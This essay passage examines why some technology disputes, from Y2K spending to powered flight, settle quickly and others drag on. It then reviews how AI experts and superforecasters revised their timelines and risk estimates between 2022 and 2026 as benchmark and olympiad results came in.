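The bet will settle how fast productivity grew, but its terms don't mention AI. If growth averaged 2% a year until the end of 2025, Brynjolfsson would win with an average of a little over 1.5% for the remaining four years. That is about the rate of the 2010s, which most people remember as disappointing. Gordon could therefore lose and still believe that AI had done little. If Brynjolfsson loses, he can say that the boom was only late, as it was with computers. To tell who is right about AI, economists would need to compare firms, and those comparisons would have the same problems as the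 studies of young workers.

### The year-2000 problem

Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so 2000 looked the same as 1900. Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste?* cites estimates that governments and firms spent $300 billion to $500 billion repairing them. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked, while others concluded that most of them had been unnecessary.

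The quiet New Year in the United States doesn't show whether Y2K repairs prevented serious failures or the threat was exaggerated, because people on both sides would have expected it. In *Y2K Aftermath*, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem judged that the threat had been real and the spending necessary, although chips built into machinery had failed much less often than experts had predicted. The committee based this judgment largely on what people knew in 1998 and early 1999. This is a good defence of the decision to spend the money, but it doesn't show what would have happened without the spending.

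Places that did little to prepare for Y2K are more informative about whether the repairs were needed. Forecasters had expected serious trouble in Italy and Russia, and governments told travellers to stay away and brought embassy staff home, but both countries had as quiet a New Year as those that had prepared more. The economist John Quiggin concludes in *Y2K* that most organisations should have waited and fixed problems as they appeared. He adds that there were signs of this before 2000. Computers were already calculating with dates after 2000, and the consultancy Gartner expected about 30% of failures to come early, yet 1999 passed without a serious incident, even in places that had repaired little.

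The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) answers that poorer countries depended less on computers and were more used to coping when things broke. Some countries also had help. According to *Computer Experts Try to Explain Why Y2K Bug's Bite Wasn't Worse*, Motorola paid for support that kept paging and radio networks in Italy running over the New Year. The same report quotes the US deputy defence secretary, who thought his analysts had gone wrong by assuming the rest of the world used computers the way Americans did.

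These replies weaken the comparison but do not invalidate it. The fact that a country repaired half as much and had no more trouble is some evidence that the last part of the spending was wasteful, at least for schools and small firms, but it is much weaker evidence about the main systems of a large bank. It was easy to test whether a single program needed repair by setting the clock forward on an unrepaired copy and seeing what broke, but there was no such test for a whole economy, in which thousands of faults might have appeared together while engineers hurried to fix them.

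The dispute has also lasted because few people wanted to settle it. Slate found in 2009 that no government, private or academic body had investigated it since the Senate committee, whose report avoided looking closely at whether the money was well spent. Those who had raised the alarm seemed embarrassed and changed the subject. If AI companies take expensive precautions and no disaster follows, people are likely to have the same argument about those precautions.

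### What closed and what stayed open

| Question | Kind of question | Could people see it and repeat it? | Time to agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people fly in a powered machine? | can it be done | hardly before August 1908, easily afterwards | nearly five years from the first flight, days from the public ones |
| Can a computer beat the best human at chess? | can it be done | yes, once strong programs were on sale | at once for the match, about ten years for any doubts |
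| Does winning at chess show intelligence? | what it means | more games don't help | still open after 29 years |
| Can neural networks learn hard tasks? | can it be done | yes, after the 2012 contest | a few years from the contest, over 40 from *Perceptrons* |
| How many Scuds did Patriots stop? | what happened | seen by millions, impossible to repeat | none by 1999 |
| Did computers speed up productivity growth? | cause and effect | public figures, no second economy | about 13 years from Solow's remark, and only in part |
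| Did the year-2000 repairs prevent a disaster? | what would otherwise have happened | for single programs only | still open after nearly 27 years |

Disputes over whether something could be done ended soon after a public demonstration that others could repeat, and the delays came before that demonstration. The Wrights' machine existed for nearly five years before most people accepted it. During that time the first premise of the convergence argument didn't hold, because experts didn't agree that the capability had arrived. Disputes over causes, meanings and what would otherwise have happened lasted for decades, and better machines did little to end them.

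The Patriot dispute fits this pattern less well. Whether a missile hit a warhead is a question of fact, much like whether a machine flew, yet experts were still arguing about it eight years later, and nobody could fight the war again with the recorders on. By contrast, whether a drug prevents strokes is a question about cause and effect, but doctors often settle it within a few years because they can run a randomised trial and then another. The ability to repeat a test may therefore matter more than the kind of question. If so, disputes about economies and averted disasters last so long mainly because nobody can rerun the events.

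Stubbornness explains less of this than you might expect. Scientific American, the French aviators, Newcomb, Oliner and Sichel all changed their minds when the evidence improved, most of them quickly. Weber is the clearest example of someone who never did. The others revised their views on the question the evidence answered, as Darwin's contemporaries did over evolution, but kept their views on the question it left open.

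### The disputes that nobody remembers

These six cases are a biased sample because historians write about long and bitter arguments and hardly ever about quick agreement. If 950 of 1,000 technical disputes end within a year, and historians write about one in a hundred of those but half of the 50 that drag on, a library will hold about 10 histories of short disputes and 25 of long ones. A reader would conclude that most disputes drag on, though only one in twenty does. The cases can therefore show how a disagreement survives the arrival of a technology, but not how often this happens.

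People also remember sceptics who were wrong better than sceptics who were right. Newcomb's 1901 article mentions an expedition to Texas, funded by Congress, to make rain by exploding dynamite in the sky. The scientists who called the idea absurd were right, but enthusiasts ridiculed them for it, and few people have heard of them now.

A better sample would start from forecasts listed before anyone knew the results. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports that a panel later judged fewer than half of them good and timely, with large differences between fields. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine features of forecasts and found that only the method and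 the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. They also found that events came sooner than forecast about as often as later, and that forecasts about computers and robots did better than others, for reasons they couldn't determine from the data. In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) checked 1990s forecasts of the weapons armies would have by 2020.

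Studies like these avoid picking disputes for their fame, though they still depend on which forecasts people thought worth publishing. They record whether a predicted technology arrived, but not whether the people who had disagreed about it then came to agree. Fye and her colleagues also measured how much interpretation each forecast needed before they could check it, and forecasts in government documents needed the most. A forecast that needs a lot of interpretation leaves more room to argue about whether it came true.

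To learn how often disagreement ends, researchers would have to pick disputes at random before anyone knew the answer, record what each side believed about the technology and its effects, and question the same people again after it arrived. They would probably find many more disputes like the one about flight, in which the doubters changed their minds after seeing a flight for themselves.

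## What AI experts did as their forecasts came due

Since 2022, researchers have recorded what experts and superforecasters expect from AI, scored the answers as results came in, and put at least one question to the same people twice. Several well-known experts have also made dated forecasts. These records are better evidence of how experts revise their views than famous quarrels are, but they contain much more about when AI will reach some ability than about what it will change or how dangerous it will be.

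### The forecasts of 2022

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants and 172 questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the questions had answers by mid-2025. Four of those were about how well AI would do on tests and contests, and AI did better on all four than most participants had expected. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes.

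| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The four results are far from independent, because similar models, improving for similar reasons, produced them all. Counted as a single observation, they favour the experts by roughly 3 to 1. Treating them as independent and multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1.

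The climate experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Experts in both fields expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat educated members of the public, but the typical participant was less accurate than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue.

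The institute wanted to know whether participants who forecast the next three years accurately held different views about long-term risks than the others did, since that might show whose fears to take seriously. The correlation between a participant's accuracy and their estimate of each risk of catastrophe by 2100 was close to zero.

These results don't rule out a link between forecasting skill and judging risk. Most of the 38 questions weren't about AI, and many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, so they did little to separate good forecasters from bad ones. Luck in the scores also makes any real link harder to detect. Suppose the true correlation between skill and a low estimate of AI risk were 0.3, and luck accounted for three quarters of the variation in the scores. The expected measured correlation would then be only 0.3 × √0.25, or 0.15, which is about the smallest that would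 be statistically significant by the usual standard in a sample of 169 people. The next large batch of answers is due in 2030. It includes whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### People who already expected AGI soon

A second test involved people with very different expectations. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, most fairly new to AI work, answered a survey about the coming year. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

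Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the forecasts with what happened. Forecasters predicted the scores on some tests very well. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, their median forecast was 40% and the best system scored 40.7%. Their forecasts were 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test and 7 too high on a programming test. They were worse at predicting AI's effects. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem, and about 0.6% did.

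Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. People can expect a later date without expecting test scores to rise more slowly. Epoch AI gives the example of Erdil, who argued publicly that AGI was decades away. He and Lifland, the *AI 2027* author, disagreed less about how fast test scores would rise than about what rising scores meant, so a year of accurate forecasts about scores can't settle which of them is right.

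In November 2026, Erdil put the chance of a software-only singularity within three years at 10–20%. This is compatible with his earlier position, because a person can think the most important changes are probably decades away and still see a 20% chance that they will come very soon.

### The panel's dates

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025, repeatedly surveys the same people with new questions. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. Disagreement therefore made up a much larger share of the variation than it did in the economists' forecasts of growth, where most of the variation came from uncertainty.

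In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes before 2039 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2065. People often quote 2050 without the 80%. The overall chance of agreement reaches 50% around 2057, when the chance conditional on agreement before 2100 reaches 62.5% (50 ÷ 80). The date also depends on the panel's demanding occupational definition of AGI, so someone who thinks AGI arrived in 2026 under a looser definition could still accept the panel's date.

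AI was approaching the panel's near-term forecasts sooner than the panel expected. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. Superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks at the same reliability in 2028, and experts expected it in 2030. Superforecasters had been more cautious about AI than experts in 2022, but by 2026 they gave slightly earlier dates, including for AGI. The 2022 and 2026 projects may not have had the same members, so this doesn't prove that individuals changed their views.

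In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), experts forecast whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or "substantially assist" in solving one, in the wording given by the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The median expert put the chance at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. OpenAI's agents did so in September 2026. This result alone is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because a tenth of the events that a good forecaster calls 10% likely should happen. It is stronger evidence when considered with the other forecasts, most of which missed in the same direction.

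The panel's best-known question drew criticism in November 2025. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked participants what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match. The institute announced that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. But a predicted share of the panel isn't a probability, just as a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean she has a 55% chance of winning. An expert who was certain that AI would end up between two scenarios, and that the panel would split 30 to 70 between them, would answer 30% for one and 70% for the other despite being certain about AI progress.

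The institute changed the wording in its report that December. Another complaint was that even the slow scenario included a lot of progress, and that panellists couldn't choose "none of these". One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covered slower worlds too, and that some panellists had thought the slow scenario was already here. That reply is fair, but it means the panellists were disagreeing about the present as well as the future.

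### Two forecasters and their dates

Individual records show who changed their mind, which a panel's median can't, and Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, have published unusually complete ones. The table gives the year by which each thought there was at least a 50% chance of AGI, defined as AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The figures come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), except those in the last row, which apply the shift of about a year and a half reported in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

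| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | 31 |
| 2022 (first seven months) | 2029 | 2050 | 21 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | 11 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 | 5 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | 3 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | 5 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 | 4 |
| April 2026 | mid-2029 | mid-2033 | 4 |

This is a clear case of two people's views converging as AI improved, almost entirely because Lifland changed his. In July 2022 he wrote that he had badly underestimated AI's progress on MATH and MMLU, two of the tests that also surprised the tournament's forecasters. He later cited high scores on a test of AI research and the output of the team's own forecasting model.

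Lifland attributes the change in his forecast in mid-2024 at least partly to spending time around people who expected AGI sooner. In 2021 he had deliberately discounted such people's views, reasoning that people who go into AI safety are more likely than others to expect AGI soon. He may have learned from his colleagues' arguments or just absorbed their mood, and it isn't possible to tell which from the dates.

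In 2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo then pushed their forecasts back after correcting their model and finding that progress was running at about 65% of their scenario's pace, by their own grading. Newspapers exaggerated the change by comparing their new medians with the scenario's date of 2027, which had been their most likely single year, not their median. In April 2026, both men moved their forecasts earlier again because the length of task that AI could complete was doubling faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

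He also shortened the tasks that his model requires AI to handle before a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. He cut their length from three years of human work to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This is a background assumption, which outsiders can't check as easily as a doubling time. Rodriguez and Cox report that by mid-2026 his median forecast for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. The team's forecasts moved earlier again in November, after METR's finding about Anthropic.

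Other experts who publish their forecasts mostly moved their dates in the same direction each year. They chose earlier dates in 2023 and 2024, later dates in 2025, and earlier dates again in 2026. Experts who move together are responding to something, but their forecasts can remain as far apart as before.

### What people learned from using the agents

Coding agents caused much of the shift in opinion in 2026. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and thought it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later, having tried newer ones, he said he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". The podcaster Rob Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, uses him as an example of a wider swing. Karpathy changed his mind as quickly and completely as Newcomb did about flight, and he too did so because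 he could see the technology work. But he changed his mind about a tool he used every day, which doesn't show that he did so about AI's effects or dangers.

In July 2026, Wiblin listed what had changed his forecast. Five developments made him expect AGI sooner, including useful agents arriving about a year early and Anthropic's rapidly growing revenue. The rapid doubling of the length of tasks AI could complete barely changed his forecast, because he had expected it. He also found one reason to expect AGI later, which was that AI was still bad at messy work with no clear measure of success, such as running a café. An AI manager at a café in Stockholm ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them and let the bank balance fall from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Overall, he moved his expected date for AGI about a year earlier.

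He thought four questions still divided people who expected superintelligence in 2028 from those who expected it 15 or more years later. Nobody knew how many skills an AI needs before it can improve itself unaided, whether today's methods leave out some crucial ability such as original insight, or how far training on tasks with checkable answers helps with tasks that lack them. Nobody knew, either, whether a shortage of chips might keep progress from speeding up much if AI did automate research. People on both sides now agreed that the agents were good, but the agents' arrival had not settled any of these questions.

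### The olympiad forecasts

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether AI will transform the world gradually or in a sudden leap. When they debated this in 2021, they looked for nearer events to which they assigned different odds, and one of the few they found was the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano set out the terms in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave less than an 8% chance that AI would be able to win gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level by solving five of the six problems.

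Yudkowsky won, but both men had thought the result unlikely. He had given it about twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who had trusted the two equally should then have put about 67% on Yudkowsky's view. Christiano had said beforehand that if he lost, Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit, which is a likelihood ratio of 2.

Christiano had also said that a gold medal would raise his credence in transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and in a very sudden takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. By March 2026 he had moved further than that. In a statement that Wiblin quotes, he wrote that AI was around the 90th percentile of the timelines he had held in 2021, and that transformative AI in one to four years fitted existing trends. The medal was only one of many results in those years, so it can't explain the whole change. But Christiano is a rare case of an expert who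 said in advance what would change his mind, and by how much, and then changed it in that direction.

Yudkowsky had less room to change his position. In September 2025, two months after the medals, he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The result of the bet supported his view that AI's abilities can arrive sooner than careful forecasters expect, but it did not test the claim in the book's title.

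### What AI will change

The panel's one repeated question was about effects. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, participants estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, the writer Nate Silver's ranking of technologies from 1 to 10. Credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these averages for people who answered both times:

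| | Mid-2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters shrank by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17 points. Both groups raised their forecasts, and the group that had expected less raised them more, which is consistent with both having seen the same surprising evidence. The gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81.

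This is the most direct measurement of convergence among AI forecasters, and it shows only modest convergence. Group averages can move closer together even while individuals move in different directions. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered twice, 15% went up by more than a point, 11% went down by more than a point, and 74% stayed within a point. The surveys were also only nine months apart, and the second closed before the autumn's mathematical results.

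The panel hasn't published newer answers to that question. In June and July 2026 it considered specific benefits instead, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The median expert thought American life expectancy would reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress was rapid, and 85 if it was slow. Forecasters expected average life satisfaction worldwide to barely change in either case.

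Narayanan and Kapoor, the most prominent sceptics about rapid effects, have started to pay more attention to self-improvement but still expect society to change slowly. They had also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions, but he retracted this in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, August 2026). He wrote that AI agents were probably level with skilled forecasters on one standard test and held five of the top ten places in a public tournament. He had doubted that language models could produce new insights, but their solutions to open mathematical problems changed his mind. He works with a company that makes such agents, though anyone can check the tournament's rankings. Narayanan and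 Kapoor's prediction still stands because the agents have only matched skilled forecasters, but it could fail soon.

### How dangerous AI is

The most famous changes of mind about danger came in 2023. Hinton left Google that May so he could speak freely about the risks. He told The New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. His new estimate was 5 to 20 years, though he was not very confident in it. In July, Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee that he and his peers had believed human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but that it might come within a few years or decades.

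Both men revised their views of when superhuman AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be at the same time, and the two changes are easy to confuse. Suppose someone thinks superhuman AI would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If their credence that it will exist by 2050 rises from 20% to 80%, their estimate of the risk by then rises from 4% to 16%, even though they think the AI itself is no more dangerous than before. Hinton also changed his mind about the technology itself. He had long assumed that making neural networks more like brains would make them smarter. By 2023 he suspected that they already learned in a better way than brains do, partly because thousands of copies can share what each one learns.

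LeCun saw the same systems but didn't change his mind about the danger. In January 2022 he had said that no model trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. Chatbots soon answered such questions correctly. That counted against his view of what language models can learn, but his confidence that AI would be safe had never depended on that view. He thinks people will design AI to be controllable, as they do other machines. In June 2023 he told the BBC that fears of AI taking over the world were "preposterously ridiculous", and he was no more worried in October 2026.

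The three Turing Award winners were further apart on danger after 2023 than before, because two became more worried while the third did not. Some of the defences experts offered resemble those Tetlock described, but bad faith isn't needed to explain the split. More capable AI gives experts good reason to be more afraid if they think nobody knows how to control it, but not if they think control is an ordinary engineering problem.

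### Agreeing about today and disagreeing about 2030

In August 2026, Anthropic asked its own staff and American adults what AI could already do and what they expected it to do in the future. It published the results that October in *The AI expectations gap*. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public.

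The poll compares Anthropic's staff with the public, so it isn't evidence that experts disagree with one another. The staff see models that nobody else has seen. They also profit if AI becomes very powerful, and many probably joined because they expected it to. The poll does show that people can agree about what AI can do today and still have very different expectations for a few years later.

A similar dispute among experts will come due within months. Anthropic predicted in 2025 that "powerful AI", with abilities to match Nobel laureates in most fields, would emerge by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make the prediction precise enough to test, and put its chance of coming true at about 6%. If Anthropic's forecast amounted to a 50% chance, a miss would be about 1.9 times as likely under the 6% estimate as under Anthropic's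 (94 ÷ 50), and a success would be about eight times as likely under Anthropic's (50 ÷ 6). The two sides may also disagree about whether the prediction came true, if by then AI has settled famous problems in mathematics but still can't run a café.
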